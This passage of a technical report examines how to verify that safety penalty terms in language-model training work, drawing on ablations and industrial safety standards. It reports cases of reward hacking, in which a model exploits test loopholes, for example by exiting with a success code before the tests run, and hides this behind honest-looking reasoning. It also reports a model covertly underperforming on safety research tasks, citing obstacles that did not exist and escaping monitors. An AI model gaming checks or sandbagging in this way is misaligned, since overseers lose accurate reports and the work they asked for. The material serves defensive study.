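More trials cannot remove the differences between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models broke, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the later training examples for 19%. All three estimates are imprecise.

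Suppose the violation rates of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.71 points, even with unlimited trials. Losing the name penalty adds 1 point, so a team could easily mistake the effect of losing it for chance. By the same formula, detecting this effect with 80% power takes about four training runs with the penalty and four without. In practice, the team needs a few more because it also has to estimate how much the runs vary.

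### Tracing the result in time

Finding the cause of a change in a model's behaviour can take months. In one harmless case, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this with faults that show up in an evaluation or a training metric and point back to a specific change. Only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4 did staff connect the word to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training outputs with and without creature words, and found that the reward for this personality favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

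The Nerdy reward left a pattern in the scores. A missing penalty would be harder to trace this way because it never reached the reward, so there are no scores to compare. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, so where a behaviour appears may not identify the term responsible.

OpenAI found the cause after GPT-5.5 had started training, and that model had the same habit. OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt of its programming tool. That is an adequate fix for a habit of mentioning goblins, but a developer would want a more reliable one for a model that helps with dangerous requests.

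A team that can't find the cause may add training examples until the bad behaviour disappears from its tests, but the penalty would still be missing. Apollo Research warns that repeatedly adding examples and retesting is a form of optimisation, which can improve the test results without removing the underlying problem. Evaluating intermediate checkpoints gives a team more time to investigate, and Apollo expects that these evaluations can run alongside training without delaying a release.

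### Ablation and dose-response

To find out what a term does to behaviour, a team has to train the model with and without it and change nothing else. This is called an ablation. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a training change as

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[y(\text{with the change})] - \mathbb{E}[y(\text{without it})]$$

where $y$ is the outcome, such as the violation rate, and the averages run over the randomness in training. An ordinary evaluation measures only one of the two outcomes. Comparing the new model with last year's doesn't supply the other, because the two models differ in many ways besides the term.

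A dose-response experiment trains models with several values of λ. If the term works as intended, the violation rate should fall as λ rises. An ordered pattern is better evidence than a single difference because it is less likely to arise by chance. With five values and no real effect, the rates would fall in the expected order in only one of 120 experiments. The experiment can also show whether a strong penalty does harm. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had reduced reward hacking in one setting, but raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty had pulled the model back towards its starting model's mix of honest and hacked answers.

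If the violation rate doesn't change with λ, the term may be detached, or it may be active and have no effect on this behaviour. The experiment can't distinguish these two cases, but a gradient test can do so in seconds.

The main obstacle to both experiments is the amount of computing they need. A three-month run on 9,600 processors uses about 21 million processor-hours, and an ablation would need at least that many more. Testing five values of λ with four runs each would take 20 runs. A term used only in later training takes less computing to study because the team can repeat just that stage. Even so, OpenAI reran the training of only one of its two GPT-5.4 models when it investigated the exposed reasoning.

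Teams therefore rely on small proxy runs. König and colleagues consider these good evidence about the small model but point out that small runs alone can't establish that a result holds at full size. For example, if a small model never attempts a sophisticated form of cheating, testing it can't show whether a penalty prevents that cheating. Removing the term only during a short period of finetuning also takes less compute than a full run, but it may not measure the term's effect in full training. Finetuning repeats the same examples several times, so experiments that use it tend to overestimate how much private data a model would leak after a single pass over the data in pretraining.

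Small runs can also mislead about which training choice is better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a dataset, and a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version did better. Using a very small learning rate made the results much more reliable, and the rankings of 23 datasets then had a correlation above 0.95 with those from a carefully tuned model eight times as large. They ranked datasets by their effect on the loss, so it is uncertain whether lowering the learning rate this far also works for safety behaviour. The method also requires 32-bit weights, since rounding could erase such small updates.

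A small ablation has another use even if its result doesn't carry over to the large model. Kaur recommends testing an evaluation on a positive control, a model known to have the problem. A small model trained without the penalty can serve as one. If an evaluation can't distinguish this model from a small model trained with the penalty, the team has little reason to expect it to detect a missing penalty in the large model.

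### A working penalty that made reasoning less faithful

An active term can also cause a new problem. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The software that tested the answers had three loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but the model earned the reward for passing whether or not it used them.

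The model learned to use the loopholes in runs with a β of 0 and in runs with a β of 0.02. With a β of 0.02, its reasoning was more often unfaithful, meaning that it worked on an honest solution and then submitted a program that cheated. A smaller Olmo model showed the same difference. In its first report, the team cautioned that it had compared very few runs, but it later repeated the comparison with three random seeds and got the same result.

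The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests an explanation. When two completions earn the same reward, the penalty preserves their relative probabilities from the reference model. Suppose the reference model openly plans to cheat in 0.01% of its attempts and then cheats in 90% of those. In all other attempts, it reasons honestly and then cheats 0.1% of the time. About 92% of its cheating follows honest-looking reasoning, and the best policy keeps that share no matter how often it cheats. With β at zero, the formula does not determine the split between the two kinds of cheating.

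*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reward, based on whether a model's answer matches the majority answer across its attempts. The penalty applies to every token, so changing a short answer is penalized less than changing the long reasoning before it.

The gradient tests and run-time checks would pass in this case, because the penalty kept the model close to its reference as intended. Only comparing the reasoning with the submitted programs could reveal the side effect. The penalty may also have had a benefit, since the 32-billion-parameter model gave fewer misaligned answers in other tests when trained with it. But the smaller model's overall rate of misaligned answers was almost the same with the penalty (4.3%) as without it (4.0%), and Golechha and colleagues note that unfaithful reasoning could make misalignment harder to detect.

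### Combining code tests with behaviour

Only the trained model's behaviour can show whether a term was worth including. A code test can't reveal that the cost model penalises a harmless scene about picking a lock, or that a correctly implemented penalty has made the model's reasoning less informative. Evaluations can also expose faults that nobody thought to write a test for, as they did with Claude Opus 4. A clean result can be strong evidence when violations would be common. If a model produces no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, its rate of harmful answers on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

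An ablation is much easier to interpret once code tests have established whether the term is active:

| Is the term active? | Result of the ablation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fewer violations with the term | The term works and helps |
| Yes | No clear difference | The term is weak, redundant or badly specified, or the experiment was too small |
| Yes | A new problem with the term | The team should change the term's design or strength |
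| No | No clear difference | The team has learned nothing about the term's value and should repair it first |
| No | A clear difference | The cause is chance, a reversed sign or something else that differed between the runs |

Without the code tests, a team could easily mistake an inactive term for a useless one. For example, a team that put $k_1$ in the loss might conclude that KL penalties make no difference, when it had never tested a working one.

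## What safety-critical engineering adds

Other industries also depend on safety functions that can fail without anyone noticing. An emergency valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years, and if it sticks, production continues as before. The operators find out when they test the valve or when an emergency requires it to close. A safety penalty can fail in the same way, because the task metrics can look just as good without it. Engineers in these industries have methods for deciding how often to test such a function and for estimating what their tests miss.

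### Dangerous undetected failures and proof tests

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), explains the terms engineers use with the standard. A safe failure may shut the plant down unnecessarily, while a dangerous failure may keep the safety function from working when it is needed. Engineers call a dangerous failure undetected if automatic diagnostics don't reveal it. An undetected failure lasts until somebody finds it with a proof test, a periodic test of the dormant function.

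A false alarm that pauses healthy training is a safe failure, whereas a detached penalty is a dangerous failure. The detached penalty is also undetected unless a check measures its gradient.

Let $h$ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and $T$ the time between proof tests. If the function worked at the last test, the chance that it has failed by time $t$ is $1 - e^{-ht}$, which is close to $ht$ while that number is small. The average over the whole interval is

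$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T h\,t\;dt = \frac{hT}{2}$$

Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand. The 2 is there because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests.

Suppose changes to the training program disable a safety term at a rate of 0.02 per week, or once every 50 weeks. If the team tests the term every four weeks, it is disabled about 0.02 × 4 / 2 = 4% of the time. Weekly tests would reduce that to 1%. Both figures are averages over many runs. With tests every four weeks, about 79% of 12-week runs would have the term working throughout, and the others would train without it for about two weeks each.

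HSE restricts the formula to safety functions that a plant needs at most once a year, and recommends testing them much more often than that, so that a test can find a stuck valve before an emergency. A training run, however, may need its safety term at almost every step, so a failure harms training immediately. A proof test can't prevent this harm, but it limits how much training the team has to repeat. The 4% is therefore an estimate of the share of the run that goes ahead without the term.

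The formula can also help a team choose the interval. If each test takes up an amount $c$ of running time, the share of the run lost to tests and dead periods together is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{hT}{2}$$

The total loss is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2c/h}$. For a one-minute test and a rate of 0.02 per week, the best interval is about 17 hours, and the loss is 0.2%. The calculation assumes that the team repeats all the training it did without the term.

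The failure rate is the least certain number in this calculation. A team that has found one disabled term in 50 weeks would estimate a rate of 0.02 per week, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.11. If the team tests every four weeks, the term could be disabled from 0.1% to 19% of the time. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing test schedules than for guaranteeing a particular level of safety.

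### Random faults and systematic faults

An engineer might object that the formula was made for hardware, where a valve can stick at a random moment because of dirt or wear. Software faults are systematic. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from its cause and goes away only when somebody changes the design, the process or something similar. Whether a given version of a training program drops the penalty therefore doesn't depend on how long the team waits.

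That is true of a program that stays the same, but training programs change constantly. Nobody knows in advance which change will disable a term, so a team can reasonably treat such changes as random. The failure rate then depends on how many changes the team makes. If one change in 1,000 disables the term and the team makes 20 changes a week, the rate averages 0.02 per week, but it is close to zero in a week without changes and far higher while somebody restructures the code. Testing after every change therefore makes more sense than testing only on a fixed schedule. Periodic tests are still useful for catching failures caused by changes the team didn't make, such as a library upgrade on the cluster.

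The hardware formula is also misleading because copies of a program fail together. A single error exposed the reasoning of at least four Claude models to reward code, whereas valves in four plants rarely stick at the same moment. Testing more often doesn't help either if the test can't detect the fault.

### What a partial test leaves out

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* works through this last problem for a valve with an illustrative failure rate of 0.016 per year. The plant shuts down for a full test only every four years, so the average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. While the plant is running, the operators can move the valve part of the way, which reveals a sticking valve or a faulty solenoid. Together these account for 0.009 of the failure rate. A partial test every three months lowers the average to about 0.015. The remaining failures, at 0.007 per year, still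 go untested for four years and contribute 0.014 of that, so even an hourly partial test would hardly lower the average further.

A gradient probe is also a partial test. Suppose faults in the loss code account for 0.012 of the weekly rate of 0.02, and faults in the data loader account for the other 0.008. If the probe catches the loss-code faults within minutes but the team checks the data only every four weeks, the term is dead about 1.6% of the time. Running the probe more often can't reduce that, but counting the safety examples in every batch could.

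HSE lists several reasons why a scheduled test may miss a failure. Some components can't be tested while the plant is running, and testing others, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, would destroy them. The automatic stop of a training run has a milder version of this problem, because a full test interrupts the run. A team can test it at a planned restart or on a small run that uses the same cluster software. *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a training run at OpenAI that September in which the alarm worked but the automatic stop failed, so engineers had to stop the run by hand.

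### Fault injection and diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect, with each kind of failure weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose misspelt settings disable a penalty at a rate of 0.006 per week, detached values at 0.004 and missing data at 0.010. A gradient probe detects the first two faults but not missing data, which causes half of the failures, so its coverage is only 50%.

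Coverage has a large effect on the time a term spends dead. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's fuller formulas, which include detected failures and repair time. Suppose the rate is 0.02 per week, run-time checks detect 90% of faults at once, a four-weekly test finds the rest, and every repair takes a day, or 0.14 weeks. A detected fault lasts 0.14 weeks and an undetected one lasts 2.14 weeks on average. The share of time without the term is

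$$0.018 \times 0.14 + 0.002 \times 2.14 \approx 0.7\%$$

Without the run-time checks, it would be 4.3%.

Engineers estimate coverage by fault injection: they introduce faults on purpose and record whether the safety mechanisms respond. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, recommends fault injection. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the standard covers systematic faults and random hardware faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. TR 5469 encourages fault injection for AI systems too. In a simulation, engineers can introduce faults into a whole system or one small part, and in combinations they couldn't produce in the real world.

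In a small copy of the production job, a training team can switch off a term, remove a dataset from one processor's loader, or make the grading service time out. Injecting two faults at once can show whether one hides the other. For example, a failed grader might make a missing reward component look like a harmless timeout.

Injecting a few faults gives only a rough estimate of the checks' coverage. If the checks catch 18 of 20 independent faults drawn at random from the kinds that occur in practice, the estimated coverage is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is 68% to 99%. The faults a team invents are also likely to be ones it had in mind when it wrote the checks. Including faults from past incidents and other teams' bug reports makes the estimate more credible.

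### Known answers at start-up

Encryption software can also fail silently, because a broken cipher's output may look as random as a correct one's. FIPS 140-3, the United States government's standard for cryptographic modules, requires a module to test its algorithms before using them. In a known-answer test, the module encrypts a fixed input with a fixed key and compares the result with a stored answer. If they differ, the module enters an error state and stops all encryption.

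A training program can test each safety term the same way every time it starts or restarts. Before the first update, it runs the term on a small test input containing the violation it should penalize, then compares the value and gradient with independently calculated answers. A mismatch should stop the program, as an invalid setting does in a fail-loud configuration. The test has to use the same settings, number format and arrangement of processors as the training run.

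NIST, the agency responsible for FIPS 140-3, publishes changes to its guidance in *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. In August 2024, it removed two alternatives to testing against known answers (comparing two implementations and built-in fault detection) because they were impractical in most cases. Comparing implementations is usually impractical for a penalty that one team invented, too, since a second implementation rarely exists. In April 2025, NIST downgraded one requirement to a recommendation because developers had trouble testing every path on which an algorithm rejects its input. The rarely used path in a hinge penalty is easier to reach because the developer can choose a fixture that exceeds the limit.

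Since September 2025, NIST's guidance has allowed a cryptographic module to store a hash of the expected answer, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single digit of the answer changes. This works for encryption because the correct output is always identical. It doesn't work for training, because rounding can change the last digits of a correct gradient. A training program has to store the expected numbers themselves and allow small differences.

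A start-up test would not detect a warm-up schedule that stalls 1,000 steps later, so a long run still needs the periodic probe. The tests also need upkeep. NIST revised its rules on algorithm self-tests three times in 2026, most recently on 20 November.

### Tracing each requirement to a test

Software for aircraft follows DO-178C, which requires developers to trace each requirement forward to the code and tests that cover it, and to trace code back to the requirement behind it. A team could keep a similar table for its safety terms:

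| Requirement | Part of the program | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely reveals a private name | Name penalty | One step with the penalty on and off, and tests of the trained model |
| The penalty applies wherever the name could come next | Risk labels from the data loader | A short text with known risky positions |
| λ is 2 throughout the run | Settings and schedule | Comparison with the run manifest |
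| The reward ignores the chain of thought | Input to each grader | Reasoning swap in every environment |
| Safety examples make up 2% of the data | List of datasets | Count of examples and unmasked tokens |

An empty cell in the last column means that nobody is checking that requirement. Anyone who wants to tidy the code can read the table from right to left to see which requirement depends on a line that looks unnecessary. For Claude Opus 4, a row for resisting harmful system prompts would have listed the one dataset that contained such prompts.

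Training has no fixed specification to trace. According to TR 5469, the training data and the loss function take the place of a specification, which makes individual aspects of behaviour hard to trace. A requirement to detect all pedestrians, for example, leaves open how to define every possible case, such as a person in a wheelchair. TR 5469 also warns that if developers add examples to reduce one risk, they can't be certain how those examples influence the model, or test that influence separately, and that examples they add later for a second risk may weaken the protection against the first.

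All of this is true of the trained model but much less true of the training term, because the team can work out exactly what the term's value and gradient should be on a fixture. TR 5469 makes a comparable distinction and treats ordinary tracing as applicable to parts of an AI system that don't depend on a particular use, such as libraries. Only the first row of the table needs open-ended tests of behaviour.

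*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* notes that engineers may need to adjust requirements during development if the AI system cannot meet them. If the team raises the penalty's allowance from 5% to 10%, the correct unweighted penalty for the violating fixture, which has a probability of 25%, falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The known-answer test then fails, which is useful because somebody has to confirm the change and update the answer before the test passes again.

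### Independent verification when models write the code

For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C also requires someone other than the author to do much of the verification. An author who has misunderstood a requirement is likely to write a test with the same mistake. For instance, if a programmer wrongly believes that a penalty should be averaged over the whole batch, the test's expected value will be diluted too.

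Models now write much of the code that trains other models, so it matters whether their effort is equally reliable on all tasks. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research and didn't disclose it. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap. Staff had also seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and cite obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's monitors missed most of this behaviour. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not identify the exact cause.

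Verification is more independent when a person writes the requirement and its expected answers, and a different model from the one that wrote the code writes the tests without seeing that code. The script that deletes the term and reruns the tests should be short enough for a person to check.

Using two copies of the same model as author and reviewer provides little independence. TR 5469 warns of a related problem with comparing two AI systems trained on the same data, because both are likely to miss whatever the data left out. For industrial plants, HSE recommends different technologies and independent maintenance and test procedures to avoid common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several protections.

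Even a small share of common failures can remove much of the benefit of a second protection. Suppose a dataset and a penalty can each prevent the same violation, each fails at a rate of 0.02 per week, and the team tests both every four weeks. If they fail independently, both are broken at the same time about 0.2% of the time. If 10% of each one's failures also disable the other, perhaps because both depend on the same settings file, the formula in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* gives about 0.6%.

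### What machine learning guidance asks of training code

Formal guidance for machine learning covers data and finished models more thoroughly than the code that trains them. TR 5469 recognises that errors during training can violate safety goals, and it recommends looking for ways to limit them at that stage. It considers assertions and error seeding (planting known errors) applicable to AI technology. But it finds certified tools difficult to use for training, which typically relies on off-the-shelf software such as TensorFlow. It contrasts this with using a certified program to run the finished model. Such a program would run a model just as dependably if the penalty term had been missing from its training.

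The most useful method in TR 5469 for this purpose is probably process failure mode and effects analysis. A team writes down how each step of the training process could fail, what would happen if it did and what would reveal the failure. TR 5469 suggests using the method to find bias and limitations in training, but it suits lost safety terms equally well. Many manufacturers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A crash at start-up might score 3 × 6 × 1 = 18, and a coefficient that silently becomes zero might score 8 × 3 × 10 = 240. The scores are subjective, but they draw attention to rare faults that would otherwise go unnoticed.

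For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). According to its introduction, AI applications vary too widely and change too quickly for detailed requirements, so it relies on an assurance argument, in which each project's developers explain why their system is safe and give the evidence. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive the AI safety requirements from sources that include the system's functions, its expected inputs and a safety analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on confidence in development frameworks and tools, but its principles for training and evaluating models take up less than a page, compared with about 16 pages for the chapter on data.

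AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, also builds a safety argument in stages. Developers who follow it record their decisions while training a model and verify the model on data they didn't use to develop it. They could use the record to document why a coefficient has a certain value, but they need a separate test to establish that the program used that value.

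More specific rules are being developed. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) listed international standards on data quality and AI life cycles as published, but one on verifying and validating AI systems as still under development. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, will have formal requirements. Its first part covers AI that developers use to design or verify safety functions, according to the German standards body's description, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period on a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. In October, ISO registered a project for general requirements on AI in vehicles, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, with later parts to cover particular methods such as machine learning.

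A draft amendment to Europe's railway software standard covers AI in support tools, such as those that generate code or automate tests. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026), a summary of the draft, mentions expectations of reproducibility, version control and integrity. A training team could partly meet the first two by recording in the run manifest which model wrote each safety term and its tests.

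Most of these documents are about machines that can injure people, and TR 5469 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A chatbot that gives deceptive answers may fall outside their scope. Its developer can still borrow the methods, but shouldn't claim compliance with the standards.

Borrowing these practices risks replacing testing with paperwork. A team could fill in the tracing table and write a persuasive assurance argument without ever running a test that can fail. Even real tests can become a formality, as HSE's inspectors have found at plants where scheduled proof tests missed some failures. Generating the table from test results makes this less likely, because the program that generates it can record a pass only if the test passed on the current version of the code and failed when a script removed the term. People still have to write the requirements,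 and a script can't detect any they forgot.
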